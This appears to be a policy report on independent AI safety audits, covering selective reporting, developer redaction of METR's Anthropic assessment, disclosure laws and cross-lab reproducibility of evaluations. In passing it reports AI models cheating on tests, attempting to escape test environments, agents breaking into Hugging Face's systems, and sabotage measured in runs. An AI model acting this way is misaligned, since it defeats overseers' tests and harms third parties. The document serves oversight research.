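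Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The site, now called Arena, has met these requests only in part. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions, and only they see the results. But if they then release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

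A developer might show an auditor five candidate versions of a model and release the one with the best safety results. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but the best score will probably overstate how safe that version is. The auditor should test the chosen version again on new tasks and publish that result and the number of candidates.

### Registering audits and filing plans

A public register could list every audit when it begins, naming the auditor and developer, the question and the expected date of the report. The auditor would later add a link to the report or explain why there wasn't one. In the earlier example, if a register lowered readers' doubt about whether a score existed from 50% to 10%, the auditor could hide only scores below 24, instead of below 41. Some evidence suggests that readers would use such a register. In an earlier version of their study, Jin, Luca and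 Martin (2015) found that people interpreted silence better when they could see how often others had disclosed good and bad results.

Developers might object that a register entry would reveal an unreleased model. The register could use a code name, as Arena does, and reveal the model's real name at release. Enforcement would be harder. Many leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, but AI auditors mostly publish on their own websites. Large customers or insurers could refuse to rely on unregistered audits. A register also wouldn't help with developers that nobody audits.

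A register suits an audit with a definite question better than exploratory work. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may start several small investigations in a week and drop most of them before the week ends. If they had to register each one, they would either waste time on paperwork or stop following hunches. Registering the whole stay and requiring a public report at the end would be more practical.

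Auditors could also file a plan that names the tests, the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure. The International Network considers this best practice. It recommends that evaluators review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model.

A strict plan could make a safety audit worse, because the most important discoveries are often surprises. For example, an auditor who reported only planned results would have left out METR's discovery of how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A developer could also train for the tests in a public plan, so the auditor should give the plan to a third party and publish it after the audit. An auditor who gets a model for three days may not have time to plan much.

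One solution is to explore first and then confirm. The International Network tells evaluators to divide their test questions, using most of them to adjust prompts and settings and keeping perhaps 20% to 30% for the final result. It calls mixing the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An auditor could look for problems however it liked, write a plan based on what it found, and then measure how often those problems occur on tasks it hadn't used. It would report which results came from which stage. This doesn't work for a rare event, such as a single attempt to escape from a test environment, because the auditor may never see it again. The auditor should report the event anyway and say that it doesn't know how often such events occur.

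Test plans set in advance are most valuable for reassuring claims and for rates. If an auditor reports that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, readers need to know that the auditor didn't try several sets of tests and report only the one with the best result. Claims that a model can do something dangerous need less protection, since choosing which results to report hardly affects them.

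### Lists, reasons and dissent

Even without a plan, an auditor can publish a full list of the tests it ran, including those it abandoned. A reader could then see whether a system passed the only test it was given or just one of five. The International Network recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried and discarded, and label each run as debugging, development or final. An auditor that already does this could produce the list with little extra work.

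A full list of an auditor's tests is hard to define when the work is exploratory. Someone who spends a day trying to provoke a model may send it 500 messages, which could count as 500 tests or as one. An auditor could make its record look better by splitting the successful tests and merging the failures. A list of thousands of items would also be useless to most readers, and some items might help attackers. The auditor could instead publish the totals for each stage and let a second auditor inspect the full records.

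Auditors should also say briefly why they left out a test, for example because it was broken, inconclusive, irrelevant or too dangerous to describe. This takes little effort, but an auditor can easily invent a respectable reason after seeing a bad result, and readers can't check whether a test was really inconclusive. In exploratory work, nobody may have decided in advance what would count as conclusive. Where possible, auditors should publish the result both with and without the runs they excluded, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the conclusion is the same either way, readers don't need to trust the auditor's reasons for excluding them.

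Finally, members of an audit team who disagree with the report could publish a dissent, as judges do. A dissent is especially useful against slanted framing, which a register or a list of tests can't reveal. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter covers disagreement between evaluators, but disagreement within a team can be just as informative.

In exploratory work, people disagree all the time and often change their minds within days, so a dissent should concern the main conclusion, not every hunch. Audit teams are also small. In a team of six, readers could probably guess who wrote an anonymous dissent, and so could a developer the dissenter hopes to work for. If the auditor publishes nothing, a dissenter can help readers only by publishing alone, which the auditor's own contracts or its agreement with the developer may forbid.

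## Redaction and the developer's control over publication

An auditor's agreement with the developer usually lets the developer remove material from the report before publication, though the auditor may want to publish everything it found. No developer is likely to grant deep access without such an agreement, because an auditor that spends weeks in its offices learns things that competitors, hackers and investors would like to know. An auditor that only tests a model anyone can buy learns nothing secret and can publish what it likes.

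### What developers want to remove

Removing material that would help malicious actors, such as the recipe for a pathogen, takes very little away from readers. The same is true of security details. A bank may need to know whether a developer's monitoring catches a misbehaving model, but it seldom needs the exact rule that triggers an alert. Publishing that rule would help attackers and perhaps future models, since developers train models on published text.

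Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to judge. When Anthropic removed parts of METR's report on Anthropic's research, it told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial and partly about safety. A rival that learned how to speed up its research could take Anthropic's customers, but it could also build dangerous models sooner, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. Outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more, because both would lead Anthropic to remove the same information.

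Developers also worry about what evaluators remember. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an engineer may be less frank about a safety problem with a colleague listening, and evaluators who see only one company can't compare it with others. Under such a ban, METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, since it has agreements with both.

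Evaluators argue that the secrets a company wants to redact are often evidence. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the two sides can end up arguing over cuts, because facts that a company treats as key trade secrets may also help show how risky a model is. The size of the overlap depends on the question. It is small when an auditor asks whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen. But the evidence on whether AI is speeding up a company's research consists largely of trade secrets, such as the scores of unreleased models and how the company divides its computing power, so redacting them would remove most of the evidence.

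### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on that question, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

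Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's approach to transparency, set out three weeks earlier, allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR disclosed both in its report, which includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and notes on the other removals that mattered to its conclusions. METR warns that it had trouble describing some of these removals clearly without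 revealing what had been removed.

Readers can still examine part of the case. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. One key assumption is how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried for it fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

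The published benchmark evidence is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's own range, 1.3 to 3, is hardly narrower. The two ranges measure different things, but the unpublished evidence doesn't seem to have made METR much more certain about the size of the acceleration.

Readers lost more information about how much of the acceleration AI caused and whether it will last. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but outsiders can't see some of the evidence it used to weigh other explanations, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree. On whether the acceleration will last, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A government deciding whether to intervene would probably care more about those bottlenecks than about last year's rate.

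Readers may also mistake the published evidence for the evidence METR relied on. The report includes informal Slack polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR called this very loose evidence. A critic could be right about the polls' flaws without addressing METR's actual reasons, which the critic can't see.

METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Second opinions are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, so redacting it does more harm than redacting clear evidence, from which most competent people would draw the same conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter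 to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Anthropic said in October that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had asked for only limited redactions. The report falls short of both because the redactions removed most of its best evidence, even if there were good reasons for them.

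### Two versions of one risk report

On the same day, METR published its review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. The risk report has public and private versions, and METR used the private one.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

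The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below 2. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. People who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was below that speed, when the private version showed that Anthropic wasn't certain. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

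Anthropic's first filing to sell shares to the public said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its report on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted text, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

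METR's report may have hastened this statement, but the first filing shows that Anthropic was already close to making it. The episode is better evidence that a heavily redacted report can still be useful, since an informed outsider used one to reach a conclusion that the company announced four days later.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This report seems to have given readers much more of what they needed. Cotra says that careful readers can interpret it about as well as she can. She is judging her own organisation's work, but nobody at METR has said anything similar about the Anthropic assessment.

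The investigators published an appendix on their methods but not their prompts or code. Cotra's reasons why outside investigations can't publish everything include limited capacity and the need to negotiate over intellectual property. A gap in a report therefore isn't always the developer's doing. Cleaning up code for others to use takes weeks, and an auditor may reasonably prefer to start the next investigation.

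The subject probably explains much of the difference between the two reports. An investigation of an incident covers what the agents did and which precautions failed, and a rival can't do much with that except avoid the same failure, whereas the Anthropic assessment dealt with how to speed up AI research. An incident also tends to leave evidence outside the developer's control, because the victim has its own records.

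### What the contracts allow

In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people who knew about the negotiations that followed told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), which summarises the report, the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

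Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publication, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers if it has made large cuts.

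These answers are more restrictive than they may sound. Anthropic's approval right applies to the newcomers, who have the least experience of resisting a developer and the most reason to want a second contract. OpenAI does not say who decides whether a cut is large. However, Stan reports that Reuters saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some developers have already accepted terms that others treat as impossible.

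Anthropic's arrangement with METR lies in between. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that the two agreed on beforehand, but it decides what belongs in each category. In its November report, METR described Anthropic's redaction right more broadly, as covering any non-public information. Under either description, METR had nobody to appeal to if it thought Anthropic had removed something more to avoid embarrassment than to protect secrets.

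METR's own history shows several kinds of control.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, spring 2026 | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information; leave the project without anyone knowing | Some supporting detail, which METR flagged only if it seemed highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Nothing |
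| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but didn't use it. However, Jurkovic and colleagues based that review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they had little confidential information to disclose. A statement that the developer removed nothing is reassuring only if the auditor had seen information the developer might want to remove.

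The spring report shows how a company can influence a text it has no right to approve. Any of the four companies could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its information, so the public can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by the report's conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but an auditor would mislead its readers if it dropped weak criticisms and kept weak praise.

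A developer's comments can also lead an auditor to soften a report. METR sent the four companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Jurkovic and colleagues also report making only small changes after Anthropic's comments, and none to their conclusions. METR handled the problem best in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research. It published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original. Readers could therefore check whether METR's criticism had become milder. Auditors can easily publish both versions unless the changes removed secrets.

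### Access against publication

If auditors refuse every agreement that lets a developer remove evidence, the developer can respond by showing them less. Anthropic could decline METR's requests one at a time, and it would presumably have declined many more if METR had been free to publish whatever it saw. Readers would then have been worse off, because an auditor can tell them that its conclusion depends on a document they can't read, but only if it has seen that document.

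Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the Anthropic report but thinks they were worth accepting if METR couldn't have published it otherwise.

The value of this bargain depends on how far readers trust the auditor. Suppose one auditor has full access and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe systems alike, but can publish only the verdict. A second auditor sees only evidence it can publish and is right 70% of the time, but readers can check all of that evidence. A clean report from the first auditor has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 2.3 for the second. But the first auditor might clear the developer whatever it found, and readers have no way to check. This table shows how that possibility reduces the value of its clean report.

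| Chance that the auditor always clears the developer | Likelihood ratio | Reader who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 33% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |

At a one-in-three chance, the secret evidence no longer helps, and a reader would do just as well with the less informed auditor. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that developers should want auditors with a reputation for toughness. An unknown auditor's verdict on hidden evidence is worth little to the developer or anyone else.

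METR has criticised Anthropic often enough that few people would put the chance anywhere near a third. People often believe a finding more readily if it embarrasses the company that allowed its publication, but readers of the November report can't use that shortcut. A finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before may alarm governments, but it could also please the investors to whom Anthropic is about to sell shares.

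### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, so even a good auditor's conclusion on the subject involves many debatable judgements. With the evidence published, outside scientists could draw their own conclusions, though they would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying.

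She expects three benefits. Companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it themselves, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from faster development than the companies' employees would, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Other experts could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

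Cotra wants competitors to be able to copy what they read about, while Anthropic removed METR's evidence to stop them from doing so. Both may be right, because they are talking about different material. Everyone gains when companies copy a better way to notice that a model is misbehaving, but anyone who wants AI development to slow down should hope that a way to double the speed of research stays secret. Cotra's argument is therefore strong for evidence about safeguards and weak for evidence about what makes research faster. Some evidence concerns both. For example, an account of how a company trains its models to behave well may also reveal how it trains them to be useful.

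A more practical objection is that an evaluator that insisted on publishing its evidence would get less access, so its verdicts would be worse. Cotra concedes that perfect transparency isn't possible and treats it as a goal. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle when an evaluator should walk away from an agreement.

The objection that hardly anyone can interpret the published evidence is weaker, because Cotra's plan needs only a few dozen competent critics.

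### What the law requires

Laws on audits and AI safety documents have faced the same conflict. The EU's Digital Services Act is the most developed example, although it covers online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an outside audit every year and publish the report within three months of receiving it. The company may remove confidential information and anything that would weaken its security or harm its users. It must then send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator and explain each removal.

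The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to send the EU's AI Office a full report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. They are supposed to include outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but it lets developers remove text from the safety documents they have to publish only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

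| Rule | What the public gets | What the public learns about removals | Who gets the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The audit report, with removals | The Act doesn't require the company to explain them publicly | The Commission and a national regulator, with reasons |
| EU code of practice | At most a summary of the developer's own report | The code doesn't require an explanation | The AI Office |
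| SB 53 | The developer's own documents, with removals | What kind of material the developer removed and why, as far as it can say safely | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years |

Under all three rules, the company is the first to decide what to remove. A regulator that receives the full text can at least object to the removals. Under SB 53, someone would first have to suspect a problem and then get the state to ask for the document. But SB 53 does more for ordinary readers, who can see that something was removed and roughly what it was.

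None of these rules would have changed METR's report on Anthropic, because the assessment was voluntary and METR isn't a developer. If a law had required both a copy for regulators, as in Europe, and an explanation for the public, as in California, officials could have checked whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions while Anthropic kept its secrets from competitors. METR's table of missing evidence went further than any of these rules requires.

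### Ways to limit redaction

The easiest improvement is a redaction log, which lists each removal with a general description and a note on whether any conclusion depends on it. METR's table is one example. In an earlier example, Lucas Sato of METR listed in an online discussion what METR's report on GPT-5 had left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the removals had affected the conclusions. Nothing in the list seems sensitive, so the list could have gone into the report itself, where more people would have seen it.

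A log is more useful if it records whether the removed evidence raised or lowered the auditor's concern. Readers can't tell this from "Anthropic removed our analysis of bottlenecks", but they could from "the removed analysis made us more worried", which would rarely help a competitor. The log should also cover every removal, not just those the auditor considers important. In its spring report on four companies, METR called its decisions about which removals to mention subjective. A log can only reveal an unjustified removal, not prevent it, and a developer that cares little about its reputation might not mind.

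Time limits can apply to both the developer's review and the redactions. A review deadline, such as two weeks, would stop the developer from delaying a report until people no longer care about the model. Redactions that expired after, say, a year would make the evidence public once competitors had less to gain from it. The expiry date would also give auditors a reason to be careful from the start, because others could eventually check their work.

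But by METR's benchmark estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it previously made in two, so evidence released after twelve months would describe models that had long been obsolete. Brinsa makes a related point about models that help build their successors. If the gap between generations keeps shrinking, the delay before disclosure may cover the whole period in which anyone could have acted. Expiry dates therefore help with checking auditors but are little use for deciding what to do about current models.

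An outside arbiter could decide disputed redactions. Judges already do something similar when they read documents in private to decide whether one side in a lawsuit may withhold them. METR came close to this role in 2025, when Anthropic showed it redacted and unredacted drafts of its own sabotage report so METR could examine the planned redactions. Nobody has done the same for a report that METR wrote. An arbiter would have to understand frontier AI, keep secrets and have no stake in any developer, and few people meet all three conditions. The arbiter would also have to work fast, perhaps within days. Disputes might be rare, because a developer that expected an expert to read its reasons would have less incentive to invent them.

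The last possibility is to give a public body the full report in confidence, and the British Parliament is now testing whether a developer will do this voluntarily. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about METR's redactions and requested the complete report. White refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding information from the public but doesn't prevent a committee from seeing it in private.

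Byrne has the stronger argument here. Anthropic's stated reason was that rivals might learn from the information, but a committee that keeps it confidential isn't a rival. The risk that politicians would leak it is a fair concern, but White's letter doesn't mention it. Anthropic had already let the equivalent of two and a half METR employees study the material for weeks, so it doesn't regard every outsider as too great a risk. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would take the decision away from the company.

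Members of Parliament would probably struggle to judge the evidence themselves, since METR's specialists found it hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise, and White's letter praises Anthropic's existing work with it. The institute could read the full report for the committee and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, without revealing any of it.

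## What reproducing a safety report would require

Even if AISI read the full version of METR's report on Anthropic, it could not tell whether METR had measured everything correctly. Someone would have to repeat the measurements to find out.

A second team can check an audit in three ways. It can recompute the conclusions from the auditor's records, repeat the tests on the same snapshot, or fixed version, of the model, or replicate the finding with a new method, such as using tasks that different people wrote.

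| Check | What the second team needs | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the conclusions | Transcripts, scores and the code that turned one into the other | Arithmetic mistakes, faulty scoring, conclusions that go beyond the data | Badly run tests, missing records, invented data |
| Repeat the tests | The same snapshot, tasks, software and settings | Lucky results, undocumented settings, invented data | Any fault that both teams share, such as an invalid test |
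| Replicate the finding | Access to the model and a precise statement of the finding | Invalid tests; findings that depend on one set of tasks or one style of prompt | Which team is wrong, if they disagree |

Recomputing usually takes the least work of any check, and it can catch faults that repeating the tests would miss. For example, in the cybersecurity test that scored error messages as answers, anyone who opened the transcripts would have noticed the problem at once.

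A successful replication is the most convincing of these checks, because different methods are less likely to produce the same error. A failed replication is hard to interpret. For example, Irregular and AISI disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra could defeat hardened networks, but they tested it on different networks, so both reports could be right.

### What happened when laboratories ran the same tests

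The best evidence on how much results differ between laboratories comes from joint tests by government institutes. In a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same school maths problems to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The Americans reported that it got 96.4% right, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%.

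The American and Singaporean teams had even put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. To explain the gap, the three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their scoring programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

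If Singapore had been the only country to test the model, the result of 89.9% would have looked plausible, even though it made the model's error rate seem more than two and a half times as high as the corrected figure. Testers found that something was wrong by repeating the test, then used the logs to identify the problem.

The teams also gave the model a reading test in which some questions had no answer. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. This time the difference came from prompting rather than a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. Teams can use logs to explain such a difference but not to remove it, so they discussed reporting a range of scores for different prompting strategies.

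For their next exercise, in February 2025, the institutes agreed on prompts and software for the cybersecurity tests in advance. This saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The exercise also tested whether two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Singaporean team ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run for the main analysis.

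The people who graded the answers were less consistent. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. A second team can therefore start from identical transcripts and still get a different score, unless it also uses the original grades.

The institutes then tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that one AI grader disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. Two laboratories could easily publish different safety scores for the same behaviour if one used human graders and the other used an AI grader.

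In the cybersecurity part of this exercise, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models ten attempts at each task. In one set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded at 45 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so at 39. Two laboratories that each tried every task only once could therefore disagree about many individual tasks purely by chance. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts, but the next five hardly reduced it.

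Most of the settings the teams varied made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool did not significantly change success rates. But raising the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, made one model noticeably worse. So a second team can sometimes get a setting wrong and still reach the same result, though nobody knows in advance which settings will matter.

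The two published accounts disagree about which model this was. The full report by Seah and colleagues names Model E, while UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. The full report is probably right, because it states the finding several times and includes the supporting data. Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025, so the evidence concerns models far behind today's.

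### The information a second team needs

A second team needs twelve kinds of information to do all three checks. Four recent documents offer guidance on what auditors or developers should record or publish.

The institutes' group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its best-practice guide in July 2026. The guide covers tests that a program or an AI model grades automatically. The network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). ISED's guidance applies to evaluations in general, while OpenAI's May 2026 playbook concentrates on agents and attempts to get around safeguards. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical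 and biological knowledge (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

In this table, "partly" means the guidance covers some of the item or only implies it. The last column applies the same list to the cybersecurity half of Seah and colleagues' report.

| Information | International Network | ISED | OpenAI | STREAM | Seah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
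| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Tools and surrounding software | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Safeguard settings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Elicitation effort and budget | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of runs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
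| Test items | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Grading method | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Raw transcripts | Partly | No | No | No | **No** |
| Exclusions | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | **Partly** |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An open model's name may not identify exactly what an auditor tested. The International Network warns that companies offering the same model can run it with different limits or with less precise arithmetic, which is cheaper but can make the model less capable. It therefore wants evaluators to record the model's supplier and version. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is a sensible way to find faults, but an auditor who investigates only those differences could miss a mistake it shares with the developer.

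A second team can compare how often the model succeeds or misbehaves, but it shouldn't expect identical transcripts. Even at a temperature of zero, when a model should always choose the most likely word, its answers can vary because of how the supplier's computers group requests.

Some important settings are easy to overlook. The model that handled high temperatures better in the agent exercise also had settings that ruled out unlikely words, which may explain why. If a report had given only the temperature, a second team would have had to guess the other settings. The surrounding software can also be unpredictable. Some of the public tests that Seah and colleagues used had a language model simulate the agent's tools, so the same request could get different replies. The institutes replaced that model with ordinary code.

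ISED gives the most useful advice on grading. It asks evaluators to disclose the formula or code for each score, the instructions they gave human graders, and the exact version and prompt of any AI grader. OpenAI is more thorough about budgets, asking for the number of attempts, the time and tokens used, and, where relevant, the expected cost of each success. But the closing list of recommended disclosures in its playbook omits statistical uncertainty. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook's practices as a basis for common standards.

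None of the four documents recommends that auditors publish all their transcripts. The International Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of what the model did and how any AI grader judged it. Others could later check the evaluation against these logs, but only if the auditor gives them access.

Developers' published reports on their own tests leave out some of what reproduction would require. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM's 23 criteria. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation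 in full, and specifying a result that would have refuted the conclusion.

Reproducing a test result requires knowing the test's format as well as its name. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question had one right answer, and both o3 and its older model o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A team that knew only the test's name could have used the harder version and wrongly concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated its models' scores. It would also have found that o3 did better than o1, a difference that OpenAI's version didn't detect.

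### One report against the list

Seah and colleagues' cybersecurity tests should be unusually easy to repeat. The 119 tasks and the agents' code are public. The report gives the temperature, the tools, the number of attempts, the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and error ranges.

But it calls the two models "Model E" and "Model F" and describes them only as open-source. This is understandable, because the institutes wanted to compare methods, not rank models, but it prevents anyone outside the exercise from repeating the tests exactly. If a second team ran the same tasks on another open model and got a different result, it couldn't tell whether the original finding was wrong or its model was different. Vij and colleagues withheld less in their report on languages, naming both models but not saying which results belonged to which.

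The other gaps are smaller. The description of the method doesn't mention safeguards, which matters because a refusal to attack a computer would count as a failed attempt. The report summarises the transcripts without including them. It notes that there is no data for Model F on the harder tasks with a doubled token limit, but doesn't give the reason, and a second team would need to know whether the runs failed, never took place or gave unusable results.

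Audits of named frontier models are likely to have different gaps. SecureBio promises to disclose which versions of a model it could use for each test, and to say if its access was inadequate. But it can hardly publish detailed questions about making pathogens more dangerous.

### When two results conflict

Suppose an auditor runs a model 300 times on a set of tasks and sees no sabotage. A second team does the same and sees sabotage three times. A newspaper might report that the second team had refuted the first, since one found a rate of 0% and the other 1%.

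The first team saw no failures in 300 runs, so it can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If the true rate was the same for both teams, each of the three failures was about equally likely to fall in either set of runs. The chance that all three would fall in the second set is ½ × ½ × ½, or about 12%. That isn't unusual enough to show that the teams measured different things.

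The evidence of a conflict gets stronger as the second team finds more failures. This table assumes that the first team found none.

| Failures in the second team's 300 runs | Chance that all would fall in the second set if the rates were equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 3% |
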